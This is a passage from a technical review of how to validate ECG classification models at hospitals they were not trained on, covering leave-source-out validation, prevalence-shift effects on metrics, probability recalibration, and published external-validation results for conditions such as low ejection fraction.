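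Pooling more hospitals doesn't remove the overestimate from K-fold validation. In a second experiment, Leinonen and colleagues trained on one source at a time, ran 5-fold validation within it and tested the model on the other four. Averaged over the five training sources, the K-fold estimate for XGBoost was too high by 0.068, the same as with four pooled sources. The overestimate for logistic regression was also nearly the same in both experiments. With pooling, the overestimate fell from 0.060 to 0.040 for the transformer but rose from 0.048 to 0.112 for the residual network. It may have risen because a network can score higher on pooled data by recognising the source, which doesn't help when all the data come from one source.

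Some of the error in the K-fold estimates may come from repeat patients. Leinonen and colleagues had no patient identifiers for four of the five sources, so they couldn't keep each person's ECGs in one fold. They considered duplicate recordings too rare to matter, but different ECGs from the same person are common in PTB-XL. Leave-source-out validation avoids this problem because a patient's ECGs normally all come from one source.

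### When leave-source-out is the wrong choice

K-fold validation, split by patient, is the right method if the hospitals that supplied the data are the ones that will use the model, as Leinonen and colleagues note. Leave-source-out validation would then underestimate the model's performance, because it withholds training data that the team has. The team should still report results for each hospital separately.

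With few sources, leave-source-out can underestimate performance even at a new hospital. Each round trains on one source fewer than the final model, which removes much of the variety in the data when there are only two or three sources. The effect can be severe for individual labels. Leaving out Chapman-Ningbo removes nearly all the atrial flutter labels, so the model has at most 413 examples to learn from. A low flutter score in that round is very weak evidence of how well a final model trained on all the sources would detect flutter.

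The estimate is also noisy when the data come from only a few centres. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes an example with three centres that use different devices and have 200 test cases each. Mixed 10-fold validation gives an accuracy of 93.0%. Leaving out one centre at a time gives 89%, 80% and 61%, or 76.7% overall. Treating the 600 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 80%, but this ignores the variation between centres. An interval calculated from the three centre results runs from 41% to beyond 100%. The guide warns that three centres are too few to represent all possible sites. With so few, the individual results are more informative than the average, and the lowest shows how badly the model has already done at a centre it wasn't trained on.

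### Choosing a model without spoiling the test

Teams usually try several versions of a model, with different learning rates, filters or numbers of passes through the data. Leave-source-out scores are a good way to choose among them, because they favour versions that work at unfamiliar hospitals. But the highest score will tend to be too high, because chance helps determine which version comes out on top. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.03 too high on average.

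Nested leave-source-out validation keeps the choice and the test apart. With five sources, it works as follows:

1. Set one source aside.
2. Run leave-source-out validation on the other four with every version, and choose the best.
3. Retrain that version on all four sources and test it once on the source set aside.
4. Repeat for each source and average the five results.
5. Choose the final version by ordinary leave-source-out validation on all five sources, and train it on all the data.

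The five rounds may choose different versions, so the average describes the team's method of building a model rather than one particular network. With ten versions, steps 1 to 4 take 205 training runs (40 to choose a version and one to test it, repeated five times), compared with 50 for ordinary leave-source-out validation. Leinonen and colleagues mention nested validation as an option but didn't need it because they didn't tune their neural networks.

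Teams must also set the preprocessing parameters without data from the held-out hospital. If a team rescales that hospital's ECGs using the hospital's average voltages, the performance estimate applies only to hospitals that can supply a batch of ECGs before they start using the model.

### The PhysioNet Challenge 2021

The 2021 competition showed that cross-validation scores can be far from results on hidden data. The organisers hid a validation set and a test set. The validation set came only from CPSC and Georgia, which also supplied training data, whereas 82% of the test set came from two institutions that supplied none.

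The score gave partial credit for confusing diagnoses with similar treatments or risks. A perfect model scored 1, and a model that always answered "sinus rhythm" scored 0. Seki, Nakano and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced-Lead ECG Classifier Model Trained with DivideMix and Model Ensemble*, report these results for their entry, which came 9th of 39 on the full twelve leads:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
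| 10-fold cross-validation on the training data | 0.701 |
| Hidden validation set | 0.623 |
| Hidden test set | 0.49 |

New hospitals can't explain the first drop, because the training data included both validation sources. The mix did change, however. Georgia supplied 78% of the validation set but only 12% of the training recordings, so the cross-validation score mostly reflected other hospitals. The second drop, of 21%, is close to the median for all teams. Reyna and colleagues broke that median down by test source:

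| Test source | In the training data? | Test recordings | Median change from the validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Yes | 1,463 | −10% |
| Georgia | Yes | 5,161 | −3% |
| University of Michigan | No | 19,642 | −14% |
| Undisclosed US institution | No | 10,000 | −39% |
| All | | 36,266 | −17% |

Scores fell most on the two unfamiliar sources, but by very different amounts. The Michigan sample was designed to roughly match the demographics of the training databases, which may have helped scores there. A team using only one of these sources as its external test would have reached a very different conclusion about its model depending on which one it used. Selection may also have raised the validation scores, since each team could submit up to ten scored entries in the official phase but only one for the final test.

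### A split by year in the Harvard-Emory database

Some recent foundation models come with splits that look like a test at a new hospital but aren't. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, pretrained a model on the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, which combines hospital recordings from Boston and Atlanta. They divided the adult ECGs by year:

| | Training (before 2021) | Validation (2021) | Test (2022) |
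|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 8,145,485 | 556,578 | 368,191 |
| From Emory | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 40.0% | 20.1% | 49.2% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 7.6% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| First-degree AV block | 3.8% | 0.1% | 6.4% |

The validation and test sets contain only Harvard ECGs. It is unclear why, since *ECG-image-database* describes Emory recordings from the same database that run to 2022. A score on this test set would show how well a model trained mainly on older Harvard ECGs performs on newer Harvard ECGs. That is useful to Harvard, but it can't show how well the model would perform at Emory or a third hospital.

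A difference between the validation and test scores would also be hard to interpret. The share of ECGs with normal sinus rhythm more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, and first-degree AV block went from 398 cases to 23,564. Patients at one hospital don't change that much in a year. Assuming they don't overlap, the labels for normal sinus rhythm, other sinus rhythm, sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia cover about 88% of the 2022 ECGs but 41% of those from 2021. Many of the 2021 ECGs are therefore probably missing labels, and a team should treat the unlabeled findings as unknown, not absent.

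A split by year can also put the same patient in both training and test data. When Song and colleagues split three other datasets, they kept each patient in only one part, but they describe this split only by year. Testing on returning patients is realistic if the model will be used at the same hospital, but it is easier than testing at a new one.

These problems have little effect on the paper's main results, because Song and colleagues used the database for pretraining and measured accuracy on six other datasets. But one of the six, the Georgia data, came from Emory University Hospital, and the pretraining data include 967,730 Emory ECGs, possibly some of the same recordings. The Georgia result therefore isn't a test at a new hospital, even though the pretraining used no diagnoses. Testing a foundation model at a new hospital requires checking that the hospital is missing from the pretraining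 data as well as the labelled set.

To estimate performance at a new hospital with the Harvard-Emory database, a team could train on Harvard's ECGs and test on Emory's, then do the reverse. This would give only two results, and the Harvard-trained model would learn from over seven times as many ECGs as the Emory-trained one. Limiting both training sets to the same size would make the two results easier to compare.

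## Read accuracy figures and reset thresholds when a disease is rarer or commoner

Testing a model on entire hospitals excluded from training is more realistic, but the resulting figures can still be misleading. Some accuracy measures change with disease prevalence even when the model reads ECGs equally well.

Right bundle branch block, for example, has a prevalence of 30.4% in the CPSC data and 3.05% in the Shandong data. The CPSC figure probably reflects how the organisers chose their recordings, but it is still the prevalence in the model's training data. For most of this section, we assume that a team trains a model on the CPSC data and uses it on the Shandong data, and that the two sources differ only in prevalence.

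### What changes when only the prevalence changes

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Under a pure prevalence shift, the ECGs within each group have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the model's scores. Sensitivity and specificity at a given cut-off therefore stay the same, as does the AUROC.

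Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, mixes the two groups. If π is the prevalence,

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The table shows the results for a cut-off where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

| | CPSC | Shandong |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs with the block | 1,858 | 710 |
| ECGs without it | 4,252 | 22,564 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,672 | 639 |
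| False alarms | 425 | 2,256 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Share of unflagged ECGs without the block | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both sources, but nearly four out of five of its alarms at Shandong are false. The F1 score falls with PPV because it is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Accuracy, the share of all ECGs classified correctly, is 90% at both sources. It is a poor measure of the model, since a model that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate at Shandong.

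A disease may be rarer or more common in a test set than at the hospital that will use the model. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that sensitivity and the false positive rate (1 − specificity) are enough to calculate PPV at any prevalence. Readers can therefore calculate a published model's PPV at their own hospital's prevalence, and should distrust a PPV from a test set with a different prevalence.

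### Why the AUPRC depends on prevalence

Lowering a model's cut-off raises its sensitivity and usually lowers its PPV. The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity (recall), and the area under it, the AUPRC, is the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Random scores give a PPV equal to the prevalence at every cut-off, so the chance-level AUPRC is about 0.30 at CPSC and 0.03 at Shandong.

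If scores within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the model in the example has an AUROC of 0.97 at both sources, but its AUPRC is 0.93 at CPSC and 0.67 at Shandong.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where the prevalence enters. If t is the score of a positive case and FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that cut-off, then

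AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all patients flagged at t]

Both measures average over the positive cases. The AUPRC also divides by the share of people flagged, which gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where that share is small. This suits a clinic that can follow up only its highest-scoring patients. McDermott and colleagues reject the common advice that the AUPRC is generally the better measure for rare conditions, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter.

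Their results also matter for teams that pool data from several hospitals, because choosing a model by its AUPRC can favour the group in which the condition is more common. In one simulation, two groups had prevalences of 5% and 1%, and the researchers repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC in the 1% group, whereas choosing by AUROC raised it in both. On real datasets, this pattern was clear only where the groups' prevalences differed a lot. Prevalence can differ between hospitals by more than that, as it does for right bundle branch block, so a team should check how well its chosen model ranks patients at the low-prevalence sites.

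### An athlete study in which AUROC fell and AUPRC rose

In *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening* (November 2026), Goelz, Lang and colleagues tested three foundation models on 43 male professional footballers in Munich, with a mean age of 20. They first adapted the models using 87,662 ECGs from the 2021 competition's data, from patients with a mean age of 59. The table gives macro-averages over the labels the two datasets share.

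| | ECG-FM | HuBERT-ECG | ECGFounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, held-out competition data | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, footballers | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| AUPRC, held-out competition data | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AUPRC, footballers | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity, held-out competition data | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, footballers | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.21, while the AUPRC rose by 0.09 to 0.21. Goelz and colleagues attribute the rise to prevalence. The footballers' most frequent findings, such as a slow heartbeat, appeared in 40–47% of them but in under 5% of the competition data.

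Prevalence can have an effect of this size. At Shandong's 3% prevalence, the example model has an AUROC of 0.97 and an AUPRC of 0.67. Under the same assumptions, a much worse model, with an AUROC of 0.84, has an AUPRC of 0.78 where 40% of patients have the finding. AUPRC can therefore rise even when a model ranks patients worse.

A change in prevalence alone leaves each label's AUROC unchanged, so it can't explain the fall in AUROC, although Goelz and colleagues suggest that the different label mix may have contributed. Their other explanations are more plausible. Athletic training changes the heart's electrical signals, a single cardiologist labelled the footballers' ECGs, and chance has a large effect in a small sample. The same models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 on six labels in ECGs from the Brazilian telehealth network, so a new hospital system alone didn't cause a similar fall there.

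The study had only 43 footballers, so some of the figures depend on one or two people. Of the ten labels in the average AUROC, two had one positive case each and a third had two. The AUROC for T-wave inversion, which one footballer had, was 1.00 for two models and 0.71 for the other. Without these three labels, the average AUROCs of ECG-FM and ECGFounder are 0.83 and 0.84, so the study gives little reason to prefer either. ECGFounder's average over all ten labels has a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.92. The overall fall in AUROC is better supported, since every model's AUROC was still lower when the footballers were resampled, but the study doesn't show whether it also occurs in women or older athletes.

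Labelling probably explains part of the loss of sensitivity. The models found 89–94% of the 18 footballers labelled "sinus bradycardia" and none of the 17 labelled just "bradycardia". Only 0.32% of the competition ECGs carry the "bradycardia" label, so the models had little chance to learn when to use it.

### Precision-recall-gain

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, proposed rescaling both axes of the precision-recall curve so that the chance level no longer depends on prevalence:

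precision gain = (PPV − π) / [(1 − π) × PPV]

recall gain = (sensitivity − π) / [(1 − π) × sensitivity]

The area under the new curve is called the AUPRG. McKeen and colleagues used it to support "prevalence-robust" evaluation of ECG-FM, and the gap between their Toronto and Boston results was narrower when measured this way.

But the area under the curve still depends on prevalence. Substituting the formula for PPV into precision gain gives 1 − (1 − specificity) / sensitivity, which contains no π, so in the example precision gain is 0.89 at both sources. Recall gain, however, rises from 0.95 at CPSC to 0.997 at Shandong. As a result, just over half of the curve's horizontal axis at Shandong covers cut-offs at which a model finds only 3% to 6% of the cases, and almost any useful model has a high precision gain there.

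As a result, the example model's AUPRG is 0.97 at CPSC and over 0.99 at Shandong. The much worse model, with an AUROC of 0.84, would still have an AUPRG of 0.96 at Shandong. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) describes AUPRG as hardly usable when positive cases are extremely rare. A narrower gap between two hospitals' AUPRGs is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well at both.

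A simpler solution is to calculate the curves for both hospitals at the same prevalence. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains how to adjust precision, F-scores, precision gain and recall gain to a different ratio of positive to negative cases. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends judging whether a model is useful at a particular hospital by drawing the curve at the prevalence expected there, and possibly at several values.

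### Correct the probabilities for the new prevalence

When only a disease's prevalence changes, a model is no longer calibrated, so a predicted probability of 0.50 no longer means a 50% risk. A formula can restore the calibration.

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with trace x has the condition are

odds(condition given x) = [P(x given condition) / P(x given no condition)] × π / (1 − π)

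The ratio in square brackets is the same at both hospitals, because P(X | Y) doesn't change. Dividing the equation for the new hospital by the one for the old hospital cancels it:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The prevalence odds are 0.437 at CPSC and 0.0315 at Shandong, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.072. A probability of 0.50, which has odds of 1, becomes 0.072 / 1.072, or 0.067. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.39. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction for any number of classes.

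The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve the AUROC. It does change which patients the model flags if the cut-off stays at a fixed probability. The table gives four possible cut-offs at Shandong under the same normal-score assumption.

| Cut-off before correction | Same cut-off after correction | Sensitivity | Specificity | ECGs flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
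| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2,895 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1,815 | 0.33 |
| 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1,416 | 0.39 |
| 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.996 | 432 | 0.78 |

Which row is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. A team should flag a patient if the expected cost of missing the condition exceeds that of a false alarm, which happens when the corrected probability is above

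cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10. Applying 0.10 to the uncorrected probabilities would flag about 5,800 ECGs instead of 1,416.

The old prevalence in the formula must be the one the model's outputs reflect, which may differ from the prevalence in the training data. Many teams give positive cases more weight in the loss, and a weight of w multiplies the model's predicted odds by w. McKeen and colleagues set w to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, which makes the model behave as though half of its training ECGs were positive, so π_old is 0.5.

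Goelz and colleagues found that the models gave most footballers with "bradycardia" a probability below 0.1, and concluded that moving the cut-off from 0.5 wouldn't recover these cases. With an unweighted loss, that wouldn't follow, because correcting for the rise in prevalence from 0.32% to 39.5% turns a probability of 0.005 into about 0.50. But they used class weights, and if these fully balanced the classes, the correction would change little and the low probabilities would be evidence that the models didn't detect bradycardia. Even so, ECG-FM's AUROC for this label was 0.81, so a much lower cut-off would probably recover some cases. HuBERT-ECG's AUROC was 0.47, so no cut-off would help.

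### Estimate the new prevalence without labels

The correction requires the disease's prevalence at the new hospital, which may be available from medical records or epidemiological studies. If it isn't, a team can estimate it by running the model on unlabelled ECGs from the hospital.

The simplest method inverts the confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect decisions from a labelled test. The model flags some true cases and some healthy people, so the share it flags is

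share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (share flagged − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At Shandong, the model would flag 12.44% of the ECGs, so the estimate is (0.1244 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 3.05%. When a condition is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot, because most of the flagged ECGs are false alarms. If the model's specificity at Shandong were actually 0.89 and the formula still used 0.90, the estimate would be 4.3%. If it were actually 0.93, the estimate would be negative.

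Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on expectation-maximisation, that uses the probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every patient's probability to the current estimate, using the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

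Suppose for simplicity that the CPSC model outputs a probability of 0.80 for every flagged ECG and 0.05 for the rest. At Shandong, the estimate would start at 30.4% and fall to 14.0%, 8.9% and 6.8% in the first three rounds. It would eventually settle at 3.05%, the same as the confusion-matrix result.

Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%, both too close to the training prevalence of 50%. Correcting with the expectation-maximisation estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true prevalence. An estimate this far off matters more for PPV than for accuracy. The CPSC model would have a PPV of 0.22 at a prevalence of 3% and 0.36 at 6%.

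### Recalibrate and reset the cut-off with local labels

A few hundred labelled ECGs from the new hospital allow a more flexible correction, called logistic recalibration:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the probabilities, and the slope, b, makes them more or less extreme. The prior correction is the special case where b = 1, and in the example a = −2.63. When there are few positive cases, fixing b at 1 and estimating only a is safer.

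Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, changes only the slope. It leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, so it can't correct for prevalence. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, compared the methods on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then sampled test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and temperature scaling didn't fix it. Adding an intercept and weighting the original labelled data by the expected prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero. It also reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average.

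The gain was similar when the assumed prevalences were slightly wrong, which is reassuring for teams that have to estimate them. But Godau and colleagues created each shift by resampling the same images, so the cases looked the same before and after. Cases at a new hospital may look different, and they still advise testing on that hospital's own data.

Few published studies make these corrections. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found one that explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that common practice still does not address prevalence shift sufficiently. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, reviewed 19 studies of models that detect or predict atrial fibrillation from a normal-looking ECG. Eleven reported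 a test on external data, but the studies reported calibration inconsistently.

Resetting a cut-off takes more labelled ECGs than shifting the probabilities, especially for a rare condition. A random sample of 1,000 Shandong ECGs would contain about 31 with right bundle branch block. If the model flagged 28 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 97%. The specificity estimate would be much more precise because it would come from the other 969 ECGs. To find more cases, cardiologists could label all the high-scoring ECGs and a random sample of the rest, as long as the analysis weights each ECG to account for the sampling. A local cut-off also relies on the labelled ECGs remaining representative of new patients, as *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes.

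### When the cases look different at the new hospital

The prior correction and both ways of estimating prevalence assume that positive cases look the same at both hospitals. Suppose Shandong's cases were milder, so the model found only 60% of them instead of 90%. It would flag 11.5% of the ECGs, and the confusion-matrix method would estimate a prevalence of 1.9% instead of 3.05%. The correction would then lower every probability too far, including for the mild cases that the model often misses.

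In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained at the Mayo Clinic to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less. They used data from 4,277 adults in a population study in two Russian cities. The prevalence of low ejection fraction was 7.8% in the Mayo data and 0.6% in the Russian data. The AUROC fell from 0.93 at Mayo to 0.82 in Russia. At the original cut-off of 0.256, sensitivity fell from 86.3% to 26.9%, while specificity rose from 85.7% to 97.4%.

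If only prevalence had differed, the old cut-off would have kept its sensitivity of about 86%. The Russian participants' scores must therefore have been lower for other reasons, such as healthier hearts or different ECG filters. This counts against Attia and colleagues' suggestion that cut-offs may need to be lower where the disease is rare.

The confusion-matrix method would have shown this without any labels. With a specificity of 85.7%, the model should flag at least 14.3% of people even if nobody is ill. It flagged 118 of the 4,277, or 2.8%, so the estimated prevalence is (0.028 − 0.143) / 0.72, or −16%. A team that gets an impossible result like this should not apply the prior correction.

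Lowering the cut-off to 0.0163 brought sensitivity back to 84.6%, but specificity dropped to 64.2%. The model then flagged 36% of the participants, and only 1.4% of those flagged had a low ejection fraction. A new cut-off can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't make the model better at ranking people with a low ejection fraction above those without. The result is uncertain because there were only 26 cases, and the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same people. Resampling the participants gave cut-offs from 0.013 to 0.040.

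The correction can also be wrong when the label depends on the trace alone. A cardiologist diagnoses right bundle branch block partly from the width of the QRS complex. If cardiologists at both hospitals label half of the ECGs with a certain borderline shape as having the block, 0.50 is the right probability for that shape at both. Changing a model's prediction from 0.50 to 0.067 would then make it worse, even if such ECGs are much rarer at Shandong.

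To find out which applies, a team can ask local cardiologists to label about 50 randomly chosen ECGs that the uncorrected model gives a probability close to 0.50. If the prior correction is right, three or four of them should have the block. If the probability depends only on the trace, about 25 should. A number in between, or well above 25, would mean the team needs local labels across the whole range of scores.

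## How ECG models have performed at hospitals they were not trained on

Low ejection fraction is the best condition for comparing results because researchers have published more external tests for it than for most other conditions. Most of these studies report both an internal and an external AUROC, and the change from internal to external ranges from a gain of 0.01 to a loss of 0.19. Here, a change of up to 0.02 counts as little or no loss because several of these AUROCs are uncertain by about that much.

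### Tests with little or no loss

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial successor to the Mayo Clinic network that Attia and colleagues tested in Russia. *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence* (Yagi, Goto and colleagues, 2022) trained the same network design separately at four hospitals, including Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and tested each version at the other three. *Contrastive Learning for Multi-Label ECG Classification with Jaccard Score–Based Sigmoid Loss* (Takahashi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect 26 findings, including low ejection fraction, on 33,732 ECGs from the University of Tokyo Hospital.

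Two studies covered other conditions. Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, predicted 15 coded diagnoses from 1.6 million ECGs recorded in Alberta, Canada. Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation*, looked for intermittent atrial fibrillation with a network that used an ECG in normal rhythm and clinical details such as age and blood pressure.

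| Study | Task | Training and test sites | Test patients | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarabanis and colleagues | Hidden atrial fibrillation | New York University (NYU); its Long Island practices | 4,215 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Low ejection fraction | University of Tokyo Hospital; a second institution | Not stated | 0.887 | 0.888 |
| *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* | Low ejection fraction | Seven US sites; three others in the same health systems | 4,092 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
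| Yagi and colleagues, Boston model | Low ejection fraction | Brigham and Women's; two US hospitals and one in Japan | Not stated | 0.913 | 0.905 to 0.915 |
| Kalmady and colleagues | 15 diagnoses (average) | Alberta hospitals; each of two specialist hospitals, left out in turn | 487,042 and 453,085 ECGs | 0.85 | 1.4% higher and 1.3% lower |
| Carter and colleagues | Low ejection fraction | Mayo Clinic; four other US institutions | 13,960 | 0.93 | 0.919 |

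The two figures in the last row use different cutoffs for ejection fraction. The 0.93 is for the original network, which detected ejection fractions of 35% or less, while the commercial version detects those of 40% or less. That change alone could explain a drop of 0.01. König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, ran a different network on ECGs from the Heart Center Leipzig. Its AUROC was 0.89 for ejection fractions below 35% and 0.88 for those below 40%.

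The commercial result applies only to ECGs that the software accepted. The four institutions each supplied 4,000 records, and the software rejected 2,040 of the 16,000. It rejected 1,719 of these because the ECG machine's low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, had an incompatible setting. The software rejected 32% of the records from Montefiore Medical Center in New York, 15% from the University of Utah, and less than 1% from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. If every rejected ECG counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls from 84.5% to 76.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 72.7%. Rejecting an unfamiliar recording is safer than returning an unreliable result, but a hospital with an incompatible filter setting would get no result for many of its patients.

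The vision transformer's external AUROC was 0.878 overall, but it ranged from 0.836 at Texas Health Resources to 0.873 at Sanford Health and 0.917 at Sharp HealthCare. Each site had more than 100 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread. The researchers also trained convolutional networks on the same patients, and the best group of these scored 0.854 internally and 0.853 externally. Both designs kept their scores at the held-out sites, most likely because those sites resembled the training sites.

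In Alberta, the two specialist hospitals supplied 30% and 28% of all the ECGs, so leaving either one out removed a large part of the training data. The small change in AUROC is good evidence that the model works across the province, but a single public health system covers all these hospitals. A patient transferred from a local hospital to a specialist one could also have ECGs in both the training and the test data, unless the researchers removed such patients.

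Performance on one diagnosis can also fall sharply while the average over many diagnoses barely changes. At the second institution in the Tokyo study, the F1 score over all 26 findings fell only from 0.503 to 0.484. F1 for pacemaker rhythm fell from 0.68 to 0.42, and the model's sensitivity for it fell from 70% to 36%, while F1 for extra beats from the ventricles rose from 0.32 to 0.44. A difference in how many patients have pacemakers would not by itself lower sensitivity, so the two institutions may record the pacemaker's electrical spikes differently or apply the label differently.

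### Tests with a clear loss

Two of the same studies also include clear losses in performance, one for Yagi's model from Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and one in Tarabanis's test in Greece. In *Multi-center retrospective cohort study applying deep learning to electrocardiograms* (2023), Vaid, Argulian and colleagues trained networks at four hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York and tested them at a fifth, Mount Sinai Morningside. The networks were trained to detect two heart-valve diseases, mitral regurgitation (a leaking valve) and aortic stenosis (a narrowed one).

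Naderi, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) reported the largest drop in performance, in *Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram*. They trained a network on ECGs from UK Biobank volunteers to detect left ventricular hypertrophy, an abnormally heavy left ventricle, as defined by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They then tested it on participants in the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP), a population study in north-eastern Germany.

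| Study | Task | Training and test sites | Test patients | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | Low ejection fraction | Yagi's online model; Leipzig | 31,944 | About 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Vaid and colleagues | Aortic stenosis | Four Mount Sinai hospitals; a fifth | About 8,100 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Tarabanis and colleagues | Hidden atrial fibrillation | NYU; two Greek hospitals | 306 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
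| Yagi and colleagues, Keio model | Low ejection fraction | Keio; three US hospitals | Not stated | 0.914 | 0.849 to 0.877 |
| Vaid and colleagues | Mitral regurgitation | Four Mount Sinai hospitals; a fifth | About 6,900 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Attia and colleagues | Low ejection fraction | Mayo Clinic; two Russian cities | 4,277 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Naderi and colleagues | Left ventricular hypertrophy | UK Biobank; SHIP | 1,423 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

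The comparison between the Keio and Boston models is the most informative because the models had the same design, the same task and almost the same internal AUROC. At Massachusetts General Hospital, with each model's cut-off set to find 80% of cases, the PPV was 0.41 for the Boston model and 0.27 for the Keio model, or about 1.4 and 2.7 false alarms for every case found.

The Boston model scored 0.915 on Keio's patients, so the Japanese ECGs were not unusually hard to read. However, Keio had the fewest recordings, 30,836 compared with 75,033 at Brigham and Women's, and the researchers used half of each set for training. Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected differences in how manufacturers' machines reduce noise, but could not check this because no hospital in the study had machines from several manufacturers.

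The Leipzig figure is a rougher comparison because the Yagi paper doesn't specify which hospital's model is the one online. The paper also gives no cut-off for the model's output, so König and colleagues calculated their own. The best cut-off for Leipzig was a predicted probability of 0.047, far below the 0.5 a user might have assumed.

At Mount Sinai, the patients' ages may partly explain why the AUROC fell more for mitral regurgitation than for aortic stenosis. The networks received age as an input. At the training hospitals, patients with mitral regurgitation were on average 5.8 years older than those without it, so age helped to tell them apart. At Morningside, the two groups had almost the same mean age (70.4 and 70.5). For aortic stenosis, the age gap narrowed from 13 years to 8.5. Mitral regurgitation was also more common at Morningside (29% of test cases, compared with 17% in the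 internal test), and its AUPRC rose from 0.59 to 0.63 even though its AUROC fell.

The Greek sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.88, so the true loss could be close to zero or as large as 0.08. The Greek test also differed from the internal one at NYU, where the normal-rhythm ECGs of patients with atrial fibrillation came from within 90 days of an ECG that showed it. In Greece they could come from any time. A network that used only the clinical details did about as well there as the one that also used the ECG, so the ECG added little despite the AUROC of 0.85.

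Part of the gap in the hypertrophy study may come from an unusually high internal score. Earlier deep-learning models had reached 0.65 and 0.72 on smaller releases of the UK Biobank data, and the same group's previous method had reached 0.85. The German participants were also younger than those in UK Biobank (52 against 65 years on average), and more of them had hypertrophy (5.8% against 1.5%).

One of the network's clinical inputs was smoking history. In UK Biobank, 61% of participants had never smoked and 34% were former smokers. The German data list 79% as former smokers and nobody as having never smoked, which is implausible for a general population, so the German study probably coded the answers differently. Naderi and colleagues themselves point to differences in the participants' health, the ECG recordings and the MRI labels.

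### What separates the two groups

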